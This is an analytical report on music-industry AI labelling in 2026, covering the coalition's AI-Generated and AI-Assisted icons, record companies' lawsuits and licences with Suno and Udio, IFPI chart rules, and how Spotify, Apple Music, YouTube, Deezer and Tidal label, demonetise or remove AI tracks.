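In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), participants liked unlabelled music about as much as music with an AI label, giving average scores of 2.89 and 2.87. Music labelled as soundtracks scored higher, at 3.15. A positive description of their own music may therefore help human musicians more than an AI icon on somebody else's track, although "soundtrack" tells listeners the music's purpose as well as suggesting a human composer.

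These experiments didn't reproduce a service where some tracks have an AI icon and most don't. On such a service, listeners could start to treat a missing icon as a stronger sign of human work. That would help honest human musicians, but it would help an uploader who hides AI use just as much. If the icon makes listeners lose interest, that uploader also has a reason to leave it off.

### Whether people understand a middle category

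There is little evidence on the AI-Assisted label. The surveys and experiments above didn't test the coalition's icons, and most were about wholly AI-generated music or simply "AI".

When surveyed, listeners distinguish between full and partial AI use. Michigan Public reports that Luminate's respondents viewed full use more negatively than partial use. The polling company Angus Reid Forum USA surveyed 1,007 American adults and found that 55% preferred artists not to use AI in their creative work. Another 26% accepted "AI-enhanced" music as long as AI didn't fully replace human artistry. An AI-Assisted label might reassure this second group but seem like a warning to the first.

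People also disagree about how much AI use should trigger disclosure. In August 2026, Luminate compared surveys about other media. For film and television, 72% of American consumers wanted companies to disclose any AI use, and 21% wanted them to disclose only major use. Among American video game players, 49% wanted full details of where developers had used AI, 31% wanted a general statement and 17% wanted disclosure only of major features. If music fans think similarly, the coalition's two icons would satisfy fans who want a general statement better than those who want details.

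Hearing the music won't help listeners interpret the middle label, so they would have to rely on the icon and on knowing what it covers. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 people with musical training to sort 18 melodies into AI-generated, human and collaborative work. The participants' answers had only a very small association with the melodies' actual origins, about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 if everyone judged every melody.

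### Who gains if an AI label lowers appeal

Members of the coalition sell or perform human recordings. If labels make some fans less willing to replay or pay for AI tracks, human recordings become more attractive by comparison, even though the music hasn't changed. Friedrichsen and colleagues make this connection when they write that transparency "may spare artists while giving consumers what they want".

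The gain would be small at present because AI music has a small share of listening. In the earlier example of a €1,000,000 royalty pool, AI tracks received about €3,050 after the service removed fake streams. If labels cut the remaining plays by a fifth, roughly the middle of Edelblum and Poe's range, and people played human music instead, about €610 a month would move to human music. If AI music grew to a quarter of all genuine streams, the same reduction would move about €50,000. The labels are therefore worth more to record companies as protection against future competition than as a way to recover money now.

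None of this shows bad faith, which would mean, for example, that the coalition's leaders expected the labels to mislead fans, or didn't believe fans wanted the information. The surveys, including one with no music company behind it, show that most people do want it. Much of the commercial benefit would arise because some fans care who made a recording and could finally act on that, so they share an interest in labels with the companies that sell human music.

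The interest isn't fully shared, though. The listeners who heard imaginary faults in a performance they believed was by AI weren't reacting to better information about its sound. A human singer who uses an AI-generated piano part could also lose listeners who take "AI-Generated" to mean that no person was involved.

Record companies also release music by artists who use AI, and an "ai" icon might make some of those recordings less appealing. If the companies declare AI use honestly, they could lose listeners even if the labels also protect them from competition. Each company would therefore have a reason to want strict labelling for its competitors, but some reluctance to apply it to its own releases.

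## What record companies did alongside: lawsuits, licences and chart rules

In the two years before July 2026, the three majors sued two leading music generators, reached some settlements and licensed music to other generators. Less than three weeks after the coalition announced its labels, they proposed rules to keep some AI recordings out of the charts. These actions were formally separate from the labelling programme, but they are better evidence of what the majors wanted than the companies' public statements, because lawsuits and licences required them to give something up.

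### From lawsuits to licences

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston and its rival Udio in New York. The RIAA coordinated both cases. In *Record Labels Sue Generative AI Companies for Copyright Infringement*, the labels' law firm, Hueston Hennigan, says this was the first time record companies had sued AI companies for infringing copyright in their sound recordings.

The majors allege that Suno and Udio copied recordings without permission to train their models. Both firms claim fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Suno has admitted that it trained its program on "tens of millions" of recordings, which "presumably" included the majors', according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Suno also points to two cases in which judges sided with AI companies that had trained on books. In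 one, the judge relied on the fact that the model's output didn't resemble the books. The record companies answer that Suno's songs compete with the recordings it trained on.

The majors stopped acting together in late 2025. Universal settled with Udio in October and agreed to build a licensed platform for making music with AI, according to The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud*. In November all three majors signed licences with Klay, another AI music company, and Warner settled with Suno. When the coalition announced its labels, each major was in a different position:

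| | Suno | Udio | Klay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing | Settled and licensed | Licensed |
| Warner | Settled and licensed | Settled and licensed | Licensed |
| Sony | Suing | Suing | Licensed |

Even Sony, which had settled with neither company, had licensed music to Klay, so none of the majors was trying to stop AI music altogether. Universal and Sony had also negotiated with Suno over a licence, but Music Business Worldwide reported that the talks had stalled.

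On 21 May 2026, Universal and Sony asked the Boston court to add 61,026 recordings to their case against Suno. The same day, Spotify announced a partnership with Universal that will let paying subscribers remix and cover songs with AI and give participating artists a share of the revenue. David Israelite, head of the American music publishers' association NMPA, defended combining lawsuits with licences in June, when he announced licences with Udio and Klay. He said that "litigating against bad AI actors and licensing good AI partners is not in conflict".

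Each new licence also helps the record companies that are still in court. When Sony sued Udio again in July, it argued that Udio's deals with Universal and Warner prove "that a functioning market exists" for licensing recordings to AI companies, as Complete Music Update (2026) reports. If such a market exists, AI companies will find it harder to argue that taking the recordings for free was fair.

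### The lawsuits since the labels were announced

On 29 June 2026, a New York judge refused to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to the 333 already in its case against Udio. Sony filed a separate suit over 30,117 recordings on 20 July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

In the Boston case, Judge F. Dennis Saylor likewise refused on 18 August to admit the 61,026 extra recordings and suggested a separate suit. Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

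The number of recordings matters because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed. The 560 recordings in the original complaint could have cost Suno at most $84 million. The maximum in the new suit is about $9 billion, while investors valued the company at $5.4 billion this year. A court is unlikely to award the maximum for every recording, but the risk gives Suno a strong reason to settle.

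Universal and Sony also accuse Suno of stream-ripping (saving audio from a streaming site as a file) and of bypassing YouTube's protection against it. In August, Saylor allowed them to add this claim to the first case. The claim may make Suno's fair use defence easier to defeat, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026). Suno admits it obtained training audio from YouTube, but disputes the record companies' right to bring the claim and accuses them of extending "an unlawful monopoly" over music.

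Suno signed licences with other companies while defending these cases. On 9 September it retired its older models and launched v6, which it says it developed with Warner, BMG and Believe. BMG is a large independent, and Believe works with independent artists and owns TuneCore, a distributor for people who release their own music. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), a Suno executive says the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" without data from Universal or Sony.

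Universal and Sony argue that v6 infringes their rights anyway. According to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, they allege that Suno used distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an older one, and they call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". Suno says it took data from its users on which of two versions of a song they preferred, not the audio they uploaded.

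On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. The same day, Saylor set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for motions that could decide the first case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. In Germany, a Munich court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026 in a case brought by GEMA, but American courts don't have to follow that ruling.

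The second complaint against Suno also cites Deezer's count of AI uploads, which the coalition had cited in July as a reason to inform fans. Universal and Sony use the count in a case about competition from AI songs. The two uses are compatible, but the lawsuit makes the companies' financial interest explicit, while the coalition's announcement did not.

### Why a company that licenses AI music might prefer a label to a ban

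Glazier called transparency "the best way to have it both ways", according to Music Business Worldwide. He meant that fans would know what they were hearing and artists could keep their tools.

A record company with AI licences could also have commercial reasons both to support AI-generated songs and to oppose them. Warner benefits from Suno's growth if its licence fees rise with it, or if it owns part of the company. The terms are secret, but Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, believes Warner received shares in Suno as part of the deal. If every streaming service banned AI-generated songs, some of Suno's customers would have less reason to pay for it, because they could no longer release what they made. But Warner also sells recordings by human artists, which compete with those songs for plays.

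A label is a compromise between these two interests. AI songs stay on the service and AI companies keep their customers, while listeners who prefer human music can choose it. A label could also protect human recordings without removing AI songs, because some listeners think less of a song once they see it is labelled as AI. A ban would affect the record companies' own artists too if it covered every song with a synthetic part.

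This is an inference from the companies' business interests, since neither Glazier nor any of the majors has given it as a reason. It fits some organisations better than others. Sony had a licence with Klay but none with Suno or Udio, so it had less to lose than Warner from a ban on their songs. SAG-AFTRA, which supported the same labels, wants to limit how record companies use synthetic voices and doesn't license recordings to AI companies.

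Some record companies have also used bans. Believe and TuneCore announced in April that they were automatically blocking AI tracks made wholly or partly with unlicensed "pirate studios". Believe licensed music to Suno in September, which doesn't contradict its ban on unlicensed tools. BMG signed a Suno licence on 12 August, in a deal that also settled Suno's past use of its music, according to Music Business Worldwide. For such companies, the licence matters at least as much as whether a person or a machine made the music.

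### The chart principles of 29 July

Believe and BMG were also among 11 companies that proposed rules for AI recordings in official music charts on 29 July. The others were Universal, Sony, Warner, Concord, Dirty Hit, Glassnote Records, HYBE, Mom+Pop Music and Partisan Records. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* lists six criteria for a recording developed with generative AI:

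1. Any generative AI service used was lawful and properly authorised.
2. The recording is "substantially human made".
3. It raises no concerns about manipulation of streams or charts.
4. It complies with the law, including copyright, related rights (such as those of performers) and personality rights (such as control over one's voice or likeness).
5. Releasing it doesn't breach the AI service's own terms.
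6. Streaming services and other outlets signal the AI use appropriately to consumers, "in accordance with any applicable legislation and/or industry labelling standards".

A chart must exclude a recording if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of the six. That is a lower standard than proof, which makes sense for a weekly chart but could be hard on a wrongly suspected artist.

The companies gave two main reasons for the rules: many AI tracks came from tools trained on artists' music without permission, and such tracks were commonly associated with streaming fraud. They also said that record companies were developing and licensing AI services that respect creators' rights. The companies were therefore promoting licensed AI while restricting its unlicensed competitors.

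But the rules also limit licensed tools. A song made entirely from a prompt fails the second criterion even if every record company has licensed the tool. If the majors had wanted only to make AI licences more valuable, they could have let such songs into the charts. The majors probably lose little by excluding them, since few would come close to charting, but the second criterion protects human artists from the majors' own business partners.

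IFPI adopted the principles the next day. It said it had applied them to the charts it manages directly, which cover 28 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. It is also working with its national groups to apply them to 24 more charts, including those of Germany, France, Italy, South Korea and Australia. IFPI's lists don't include the main charts of the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan. In the United States, Billboard already uses Deezer's detector to identify AI-generated songs on its charts.

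Like the labels, the chart rules don't depend on who wrote a song, as the Hypebot guest post *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) points out. A human band could therefore reach number one with a song that AI wrote.

### How a voluntary label can become a condition of chart entry

The sixth criterion connects the charts to the coalition's labels without naming them. In the same press release, IFPI described the labels as a unified approach to labelling. In Australia, ARIA calls them a "labelling standard", which is close to the criterion's wording.

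Suppose a band records a song with a human singer and human players, and uses a licensed AI tool for the backing vocals. The coalition would classify the song as AI-Assisted, but the band could choose not to label it on the streaming service. If the song sold well enough to chart, a chart compiler who learned about the backing vocals could exclude it because consumers weren't told about the AI. A band that wanted to chart would therefore need the label.

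The criterion has little effect on wholly AI-generated tracks, because the second criterion already excludes them. It matters mainly for AI-Assisted recordings, which are the hardest to recognise with detectors. A compiler would usually have to rely on the artist's declaration, a tip from someone who worked on the record or a public admission. The criterion also refers only to "applicable" standards, so a band could reasonably object if the streaming service didn't yet display the coalition's labels.

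The six chart criteria require a recording to be "substantially human made", a phrase that is not yet fully defined, according to Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts*. They don't automatically exclude every track classified as AI-Generated, although Houghton (2026) says they do in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*. A song with a human singer and an AI-generated lead piano part would be AI-Generated under the coalition's examples, but a chart compiler might still consider it substantially human made.

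Australia comes closest to Houghton's reading because ARIA uses the coalition's definitions to separate AI-generated recordings from AI-assisted ones. ARIA can remove a recording it finds ineligible from past and future charts, withdraw its sales accreditations and ask for the return of a number one award. Artists can dispute an exclusion and submit evidence. Herd, ARIA's chief executive, asked radio stations to adopt similar rules, which would extend the definitions' influence beyond the charts.

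These penalties make honest labelling less attractive. A musician who correctly chooses AI-Generated may give up any chance of charting. Choosing AI-Assisted keeps that chance, as does declaring nothing if the chart compiler doesn't find out. This gives musicians and record companies a clear reason to choose the milder label in borderline cases.

Chris Castle, a music lawyer whom Houghton quotes, sees the labels and the chart rules together as "the foundations of an AI governance framework for recorded music". He expects reliable AI metadata to help with royalties, fraud and licence compliance as well as charts. These uses are mostly for companies rather than fans. His view doesn't show what the coalition intended, but IFPI, one of its two leaders, found a second use for the labels within 20 days. The charts also need a way to separate AI-assisted from AI-generated music, which the coalition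 had just provided.

### Authorised tools and the labels

The labels don't show whether an AI tool was licensed, but the chart rules exclude recordings made with unlicensed tools. The table below applies both systems to a few recordings. It assumes that musicians who declare AI use choose the correct label and that the recordings meet all the other criteria.

| Recording | Label | Eligible for charts under the principles? |
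|---|---|---|
| Human band with AI backing vocals from a licensed tool | AI-Assisted | Yes |
| The same recording, with the AI use undeclared | None | Probably not, if the compiler finds out |
| Human band with AI backing vocals from an unlicensed tool | AI-Assisted | No |
| Song made entirely from a prompt with a licensed tool | AI-Generated | No |

A fan would see the same icon on the first and third recordings, although only the first could chart. This is evidence that the coalition designed the labels to describe how people make recordings, as it said, because labels meant mainly to promote licensed AI or shame unlicensed AI companies would probably have distinguished between the two.

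Another likely reason for the omission is that the majors disagree about which tools are legitimate, and the chart rule doesn't resolve this. Warner, BMG, Believe, Universal and Sony all proposed that an AI service must be "properly authorised and lawful", but the principles don't specify who decides. If a band uses v6 for its backing vocals, two of these companies could give a chart compiler opposite answers about whether v6 qualifies.

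The companies could agree on the chart rule because a compiler needs to apply it only to songs that sell well enough to chart. An icon would require a decision on every AI-assisted track on a streaming service, including tracks made with several tools. ARIA's announcement mostly emphasises human involvement, though Fortune (2026) reports that any AI services used for Australian chart entries must also be legal. Herd said publicly that "a chart that rewards unlicensed AI output" would undermine the recorded music ARIA represents.

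The fifth criterion gives AI companies and their licensors some control over which songs can chart. If a licensed service forbids its users to release the songs they make, a song released anyway can't chart, even if it infringes nobody's copyright. Record companies can negotiate such terms when they license their music, and the criterion would then help enforce them.

### What artists asked the record companies to disclose

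On 22 June, 18 days before the coalition called for transparency towards fans, artists, songwriters and managers asked for transparency from the record companies. The European Music Managers Alliance organised an open letter from 31 groups, which Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) describes. They included the Featured Artists Coalition and the Ivors Academy in Britain, and the Music Artists Coalition, the Artist Rights Alliance and the Black Music Action Coalition in the United States. They wanted record companies and publishers to commit to three things:

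- **Consent.** Artists and songwriters should be able to refuse the use of their music in AI systems, and companies should stop including them by default.
- **Fair compensation.** Creators should know what percentage of the revenue goes to them, to the record company or publisher, and to the AI company.
- **Transparency.** Creators should get clear information before a company makes an AI deal, early enough to make a decision.

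According to the letter, some musicians had received emails about AI deals, but these often said the company would opt them in by default. The signatories also argued that artists and songwriters hold many of the relevant rights themselves, including rights in their image and personality. Annabella Coldrick, head of the British managers' organisation MMF, told the record companies, "These rights are not yours to sell." She pointed out that managers and artists had supported the companies in demanding that AI developers seek consent, and said they were now asking for "the same courtesy".

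The majors have promised to ask artists before anyone clones their voices, and songwriters before anyone uses AI to remix their songs. They don't generally ask for consent before licensing recordings to train AI models. This distinction may seem reasonable to a company that owns the recordings and already licenses them for other uses, such as films. But a singer may feel very differently about a film using one of her records than about a model learning from them to produce competing songs.

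IFPI replied for the record companies, saying that the majors had "sued infringers, pushed for legislation and developed new licensing models" to protect artists and get them paid. It asked everyone to unite against irresponsible AI companies. The lawsuits partly support IFPI's claim, since without them Suno and Udio would probably have had little reason to pay anyone. But IFPI did not respond to the demands for consent or a breakdown of the money, and the letter's complaint was about the record companies' own conduct.

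The American Federation of Musicians had already sued Universal and Warner over the division of AI settlement money, as Tech Times reports in *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

The record companies were more open with fans than they were about their deals with AI companies. In September, outsiders still did not know the terms of Warner's licence with Suno. Some deals let creators choose whether to take part. Universal's project with Spotify is for participating artists, and NMPA said it would tell its members how to opt in to the Udio and Klay licences. But NMPA had not disclosed how songwriters would be paid.

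Record companies have legitimate reasons to keep contracts secret, especially while negotiating with other AI firms. Publishing Warner's price for its catalogue could weaken its position in the next negotiation. But the letter's demands don't necessarily require publication. A record company could tell its artists privately which AI companies may use their recordings and how it will divide the money, and let them decide whether to take part.

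The coalition's proposal included no such commitment. Under its system, artists should tell the public when they use an AI tool, but a record company doesn't have to tell artists that it has licensed their recordings to train that tool. At least three signatories of the June letter belong to the Human Artistry Campaign, so people within the wider alliance knew of these demands before July, though the coalition's leaders may have regarded them as a separate matter.

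## How streaming services, AI companies and critics responded

A record company can declare that a recording uses AI, but listeners will see a label only if a streaming service displays it. No service signed the July announcement, but by early December 2026 several of the largest had begun to mark AI music, and some had excluded it from royalties or decided to delete it. They used their own rules and wording, so a song could carry an AI label on one service and none on another.

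### The first replies

The Digital Media Association (DIMA), a trade body for streaming services, replied on the day of the announcement. Its members include Amazon, Apple Music, Pandora, Qobuz, Spotify, Tidal and YouTube. DIMA (2026) said it was following the news closely and looked forward to "more detailed and accurate AI metadata". Its chief executive, Graham Davies, said this would help services give fans the transparency they deserve. He didn't say that any service would display the coalition's labels.

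Davies also said that DIMA's members "rely on industry partners" for such information. That is true of most metadata, since a service can't work out by itself who owns or produced a recording. It is only partly true of AI, because Apple Music and Tidal were already using detectors to identify fully AI-generated tracks. Davies didn't mention detection. He welcomed the work that the coalition's plan would give to record companies and distributors, but left open the part that services would have to do. He was replying on the first day, though, and promised to keep working with record companies, artists, distributors and the standards body DDEX.

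Suno also supported transparency in general terms, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support* (2026). It cited its investments in watermarking and audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording by its sound. But it argued that artists, rightsholders, distributors and streaming services should decide together how disclosures appear to listeners, rather than leaving AI companies to decide alone.

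Suno gives up little by taking that position, since it leaves the visible label to others. Its watermark could matter more. Most of the AI tracks that Tidal tagged seem to come from Suno, so a service that could read the watermark would catch most of the fully AI-generated music it receives without having to trust the uploader. Hypebot mentions no commitment by Suno to let services read it.

Deezer needed the coalition's system least because it already had its own. It started tagging AI music in June 2025, the first major service to do so, after its researchers spent two and a half years working on the detector, according to Michigan Public (2025). After the July announcement, Deezer kept its own tag and added to it. In October it promised to let users hide AI tracks from search by the end of 2026, Boles reports.

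### How a declaration reaches a listener

Suppose a singer's producer uses an AI generator for the strings on her new song, and she wants her fans to know. Under self-declaration, the information has to pass through four steps:

1. The producer tells the singer, who tells her distributor when she uploads the song.
2. The distributor writes the disclosure into a DDEX message called an Electronic Release Notification, which describes the release to a streaming service.
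3. The service reads the message and stores the disclosure with the track.
4. The service displays it.

Anyone in this chain can fail to pass the information on, often without meaning to. The producer may forget to mention the strings, or may have bought them from somebody who never said how they were made. CD Baby's *August Partner Platform Updates* (2026) advises musicians who use the distributor to document any AI in their music. This is sensible because a distributor may ask about a string part long after the recording session.

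The distributor may not ask about AI on its upload form, or its software may be out of date. YouTube accepts notifications in versions 3.4 to 3.8 of the DDEX format as well as the newer 4.3. DDEX has added AI disclosures to only some of its standards, so a distributor that still sends an older version may have no proper place to put the disclosure.

For months, Apple Music collected AI labels without showing them to listeners. Apple introduced its Transparency Tags in March 2026, and AppleInsider reported in *AI content in Apple Music can now be labeled* that AI content would be easier to spot if record companies and distributors declared it. But the distributor RouteNote explains that Apple kept the tags in its delivery system, where listeners couldn't see them.

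Platform detection avoids all four steps but has different weaknesses. A detector can't determine from the audio whether a person wrote the lyrics, and it can easily miss minor AI use in a human recording or music from an unfamiliar generator.

Detectors can also miss AI tracks, which leaves listeners uninformed, as a dishonest declaration would, or flag an honest musician's work by mistake. The harm to the musician depends on the service's rules, since a wrong tag is embarrassing but a wrong deletion removes their release. Neither method can replace the other, because a declaration is likely to reveal the AI strings, which a detector would probably miss, but only a detector is likely to catch someone who lies about a song made entirely from a prompt.

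### What each service did

The table shows the main services' systems in early December 2026.

| Service | How it learns about AI use | What listeners see | What else happens to fully AI-generated tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Voluntary declarations for song credits | AI Credits, since April 2026; AI Persona badge on artist profiles, announced 11 August | Spotify says it doesn't promote them |
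| Apple Music | Declarations, which it has said it will require; its own detector | "Made With AI" label, promised for later in 2026 | No ban |
| YouTube | Its own technology, declarations and watermarks | Label in YouTube Music's player, from 14 October | No share of subscription money, a change still rolling out |
| Deezer | Detection | Tag, since June 2025 | No place in automatic recommendations or editorial playlists |
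| Tidal | Detection and distributors' metadata | Tag, since June 2026 | No royalties since June; deletion from 9 December |

#### Spotify and Apple Music

Spotify's AI Credits appear only when an artist, record company or distributor chooses to provide the information, according to RouteNote. Listeners have to open a song's credits to see them.

The AI Persona badge, which goes on an artist's profile, is easier to notice, but it shows whether the artist's persona is AI-generated, not whether the music is. When Spotify introduced the idea, it said that listeners dislike finding a profile that seems human and then learning that the persona is AI-generated, as Giella reports. A human singer who uses an AI-generated piano part wouldn't get the badge, although her recording counts as AI-Generated under the coalition's wording. A real person who releases songs made entirely with Suno under his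 own name and photograph presumably wouldn't get it either.

Even so, the badge was a considerable change for Spotify. In August 2025, Michigan Public carried a statement that Spotify "doesn't dictate how artists present their work", including whether they use real names or pseudonyms. A year later, it was asking artists whether they were human. According to Boles, by November it had also introduced a tool that lets artists block AI uploads under their names.

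Apple Music made its optional AI declarations compulsory. On 20 August, Apple told record companies and distributors by email that they must tag any content in which AI created "a material portion", and that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. Alston (2026) noticed that Apple's public technical specification still called the tags optional two days later, in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*. On 24 November, Boles still described Apple as moving towards the visible label.

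It isn't entirely clear which songs will carry the label. Alston writes that all music with the tags will receive it, which would include a human band's song with a substantial AI part. But CD Baby tells its musicians that the label will mean a track was "primarily derived from a generative AI service". If Alston is right, a singer who uses AI strings might get the same label as someone who typed a single sentence into Suno, which is the problem the coalition's second label is meant to solve.

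Because Apple's tags also cover compositions, the new rule makes disclosure compulsory even for an AI-written song that a human band performs.

#### YouTube

YouTube Music began rolling out its label on 14 October for songs "created primarily using generative AI". *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen* (Li, 2026) gives YouTube's example, a song whose composition and vocals both came from a generative model. Listeners can tap the label for more information, and YouTube plans to add it to its main app, according to *Hate AI songs?* (McNeal, 2026).

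YouTube's word "primarily" is close to the coalition's phrase "the primary portion of the creative elements". But YouTube counts the composition and has no label for songs that use less AI.

For videos, YouTube had already stopped relying only on what uploaders declare. In May 2026 it began labelling realistic AI videos that its systems detect, even if the creator disclosed nothing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* (2026). The prominent label applies to photorealistic music videos but not to stylised or animated ones. Music Business Worldwide points out that this gives artists who want to avoid the label a reason to prefer animation.

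On 4 December YouTube went beyond labelling and announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts, so that more of what subscribers pay would go to human artists. Diab (2026), YouTube's head of recorded music business development, made the announcement in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. The change was still rolling out when he wrote, although Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*, describes it as already complete.

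Fully AI-generated tracks can still earn advertising money on YouTube, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song still get subscription royalties. YouTube therefore has different thresholds for labelling and payment, so a song that is mostly but not wholly AI-generated may carry the label and still earn a full share.

Diab told the Financial Times that low-effort AI music was taking market share and money from human artists, but that the financial effect on them had not been significant so far. He wouldn't say how much AI music YouTube has. The limited financial effect he described fits the small share of listening that other services report for AI music, and suggests that YouTube acted more to prevent a future problem than to fix a large current one.

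Constantin cites a Financial Times report that executives from record companies and elsewhere in the music industry lobbied YouTube for months to remove fully AI-generated songs from subscription payouts, and pressed Spotify to do the same. She doesn't name the executives or say whether they came from the coalition's member companies. But Michael Nash, chief digital officer of RIAA member Universal, called the exclusion "a very meaningful step" in YouTube's announcement. In July the coalition had proposed nothing about payment, so at least part of the music industry wanted services to do more with AI identification than inform fans.

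YouTube also launched a tool that looks for AI imitations of an artist's singing voice. The artist can ask YouTube to remove a match or leave it up. The coalition's labels don't give singers this control. But the tool helps only artists who sign up, and they or their representatives must decide about each match.

#### Tidal's move from tags to deletion

Tidal changed its policy twice in six months. In June it began tagging wholly AI-generated tracks and stopped paying royalties on them, but still accepted them if they didn't deceive listeners or exploit an artist's likeness. On 24 November it announced it would reject new wholly AI-generated tracks from 9 December and remove existing ones by the start of 2027. Its music lead, whose surname press reports spell as both Anderson and Andersen, said tagging and withholding royalties hadn't been enough.

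Recordings that musicians made with AI assistance can stay on Tidal. Tidal will use the distributor's metadata, among other things, to decide which tracks are wholly AI-generated, so a distributor that honestly describes a track as made only with generative AI will have it rejected.

Boles argues that Tidal gave up little with the ban because almost nobody played the tracks, and that a service where AI songs had real audiences would face a harder decision. This is a plausible reason why larger services have preferred labels, filters and payment rules. Apple Music, for example, has kept to labels (MacRumors, *Tidal Bans AI Music, While Apple Music Sticks to Labels*, 2026).

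The detector's errors will hurt musicians whose recordings it mistakes for AI music. At recent volumes, Tidal would receive about 110,000 human recordings a day, and even with a false alarm rate of 0.02%, it would wrongly reject about 20 of them. Boles found no report of an appeals process.

In January, Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music made wholly or substantially by AI. Qobuz, like Deezer, labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations. Amazon Music has systems against deception, spam and impersonation but no other explicit policy on AI music, according to Giella. SoundCloud promised an "artist-first" approach and invited musicians to roundtables, which is much less specific than the other services' rules.

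### Whether anyone adopted the coalition's two labels

Hypebot reported that, three days after the announcement, no major service had said it would adopt the coalition's labels. The systems that Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube announced over the following months all use different terms, and none has both an "AI-Generated" and an "AI-Assisted" label.

These differences affect how a song is labelled and whether it is permitted. Suppose someone writes lyrics and has Suno produce the rest. The coalition would call the recording AI-Generated. Apple would require a tag, YouTube would probably add its label and Deezer's detector would probably tag the audio. Spotify's credits would show the AI only if the uploader declared it. It is less certain whether Tidal would permit the song, because Boles describes the permitted tracks as those where a human artist "still writes, performs or produces". The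 uploader could argue that writing the lyrics is enough, though Tidal might well disagree.

Under the coalition's examples, a recording by a singer who writes and performs her own song but generates the lead piano part would also be labelled AI-Generated. Tidal would keep it, and YouTube would probably not consider it primarily AI-made. If these services adopted the coalition's categories and applied their present penalties to everything labelled AI-Generated, Tidal could remove the recording and the singer could lose her subscription royalties on YouTube. The services therefore have good reason to keep a narrower category for penalties, whatever labels they show listeners.

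Services now label more AI music than they did in July, and Apple's compulsory declarations would give the coalition much of the metadata that a two-label system needs. The coalition's contribution to this progress is unclear, because Apple's tags and Spotify's credits came before its announcement and new European disclosure rules took effect soon after it.

### The leaked record-company study

On 7 December 2026 the Guardian reported on a leaked study by one of the three majors, which it didn't name. The study covered how Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube label AI-generated music, according to a report on the article by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, titled *The Guardian*. AI-generated songs with millions of plays had no AI label on these services. Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, adds that the same fully AI-generated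 release could have an AI label on one service and none on another. Examples included songs by the AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue.

The record company rated Deezer as the most consistent. When the Guardian sent the services specific tracks and artist pages, their answers varied:

- **Spotify** said it was working on transparency and didn't promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists. It labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans, but the flagged acts that presented themselves as human were still unlabelled when the Guardian published.
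- **Apple Music** said it was notifying the record companies and distributors concerned, so that they could review the tracks and add AI tags.
- **YouTube** updated the unlabelled tracks.
- **Deezer** said uploaders can use special tools to strip the traces that its detector looks for, and that a future update would probably catch the flagged tracks.
- **Tidal** didn't comment.

A major record company has an interest in showing that services label AI music badly, and whoever leaked the study may have wanted to put pressure on the services. Houghton doesn't say how many tracks the company checked or how it chose them, so his account is not a sound basis for estimating what share of AI music goes unlabelled. His summary also contains at least one error: he gives 2025 instead of April 2026 as the date of Deezer's finding that 44% of uploads were AI-generated.

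The individual cases still look well founded. YouTube changed its labels after the Guardian asked, and Deezer explained how such tracks get through. Neither response would make much sense if the record company had mistaken human recordings for AI.

Apple has its own detector, but it still relied on self-declaration when a newspaper pointed out unlabelled tracks, and went back to the companies that had delivered them without a tag. A fair argument for this is that those companies know more about how a recording was made and can correct a false alarm. But it also leaves the decision with businesses that may have been careless or dishonest the first time.

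Journalists had noticed the inconsistency months earlier. In June, Music Business Worldwide's *Label the slop* described how its writer heard a song in a British clothes shop and identified the act as Sunlashed. Deezer had tagged the act as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music showed no such label. He wrote that he couldn't understand why, and that he wasn't alone. Dennis Kooker, a senior Sony Music executive, had raised labelling by streaming services in March, at the launch of IFPI's *Global Music Report*.

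### Will uploaders declare what they could hide?

Critics of self-declaration argue that uploaders with the strongest reasons to hide their use of AI are the least likely to declare it. Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told the Guardian that services were "very permissive" and still relied too much on uploaders to disclose AI use voluntarily. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, the former head of the British industry body UK Music, rejected the argument that AI music is too hard to police. He cited Deezer's action on royalties, Tidal's coming ban and YouTube's tools against fakes as proof that services can act. Tom Morrison, a Liberal Democrat member of the British Parliament, wanted a national investigation and faster copyright reform.

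The services' new penalties strengthen the critics' case. Tidal rejects a track if the uploader declares it fully AI-generated. If he hides this, the result is much the same when the detector catches him, but the track stays up when it doesn't, so he gains nothing by being honest. Chart rules give artists a similar reason to understate their AI use. To change this, services or distributors would have to punish a false declaration more heavily than the AI use itself, for example by closing the uploader's account. Apple has made declarations compulsory, but Alston, describing its email, mentions no penalty for leaving one out.

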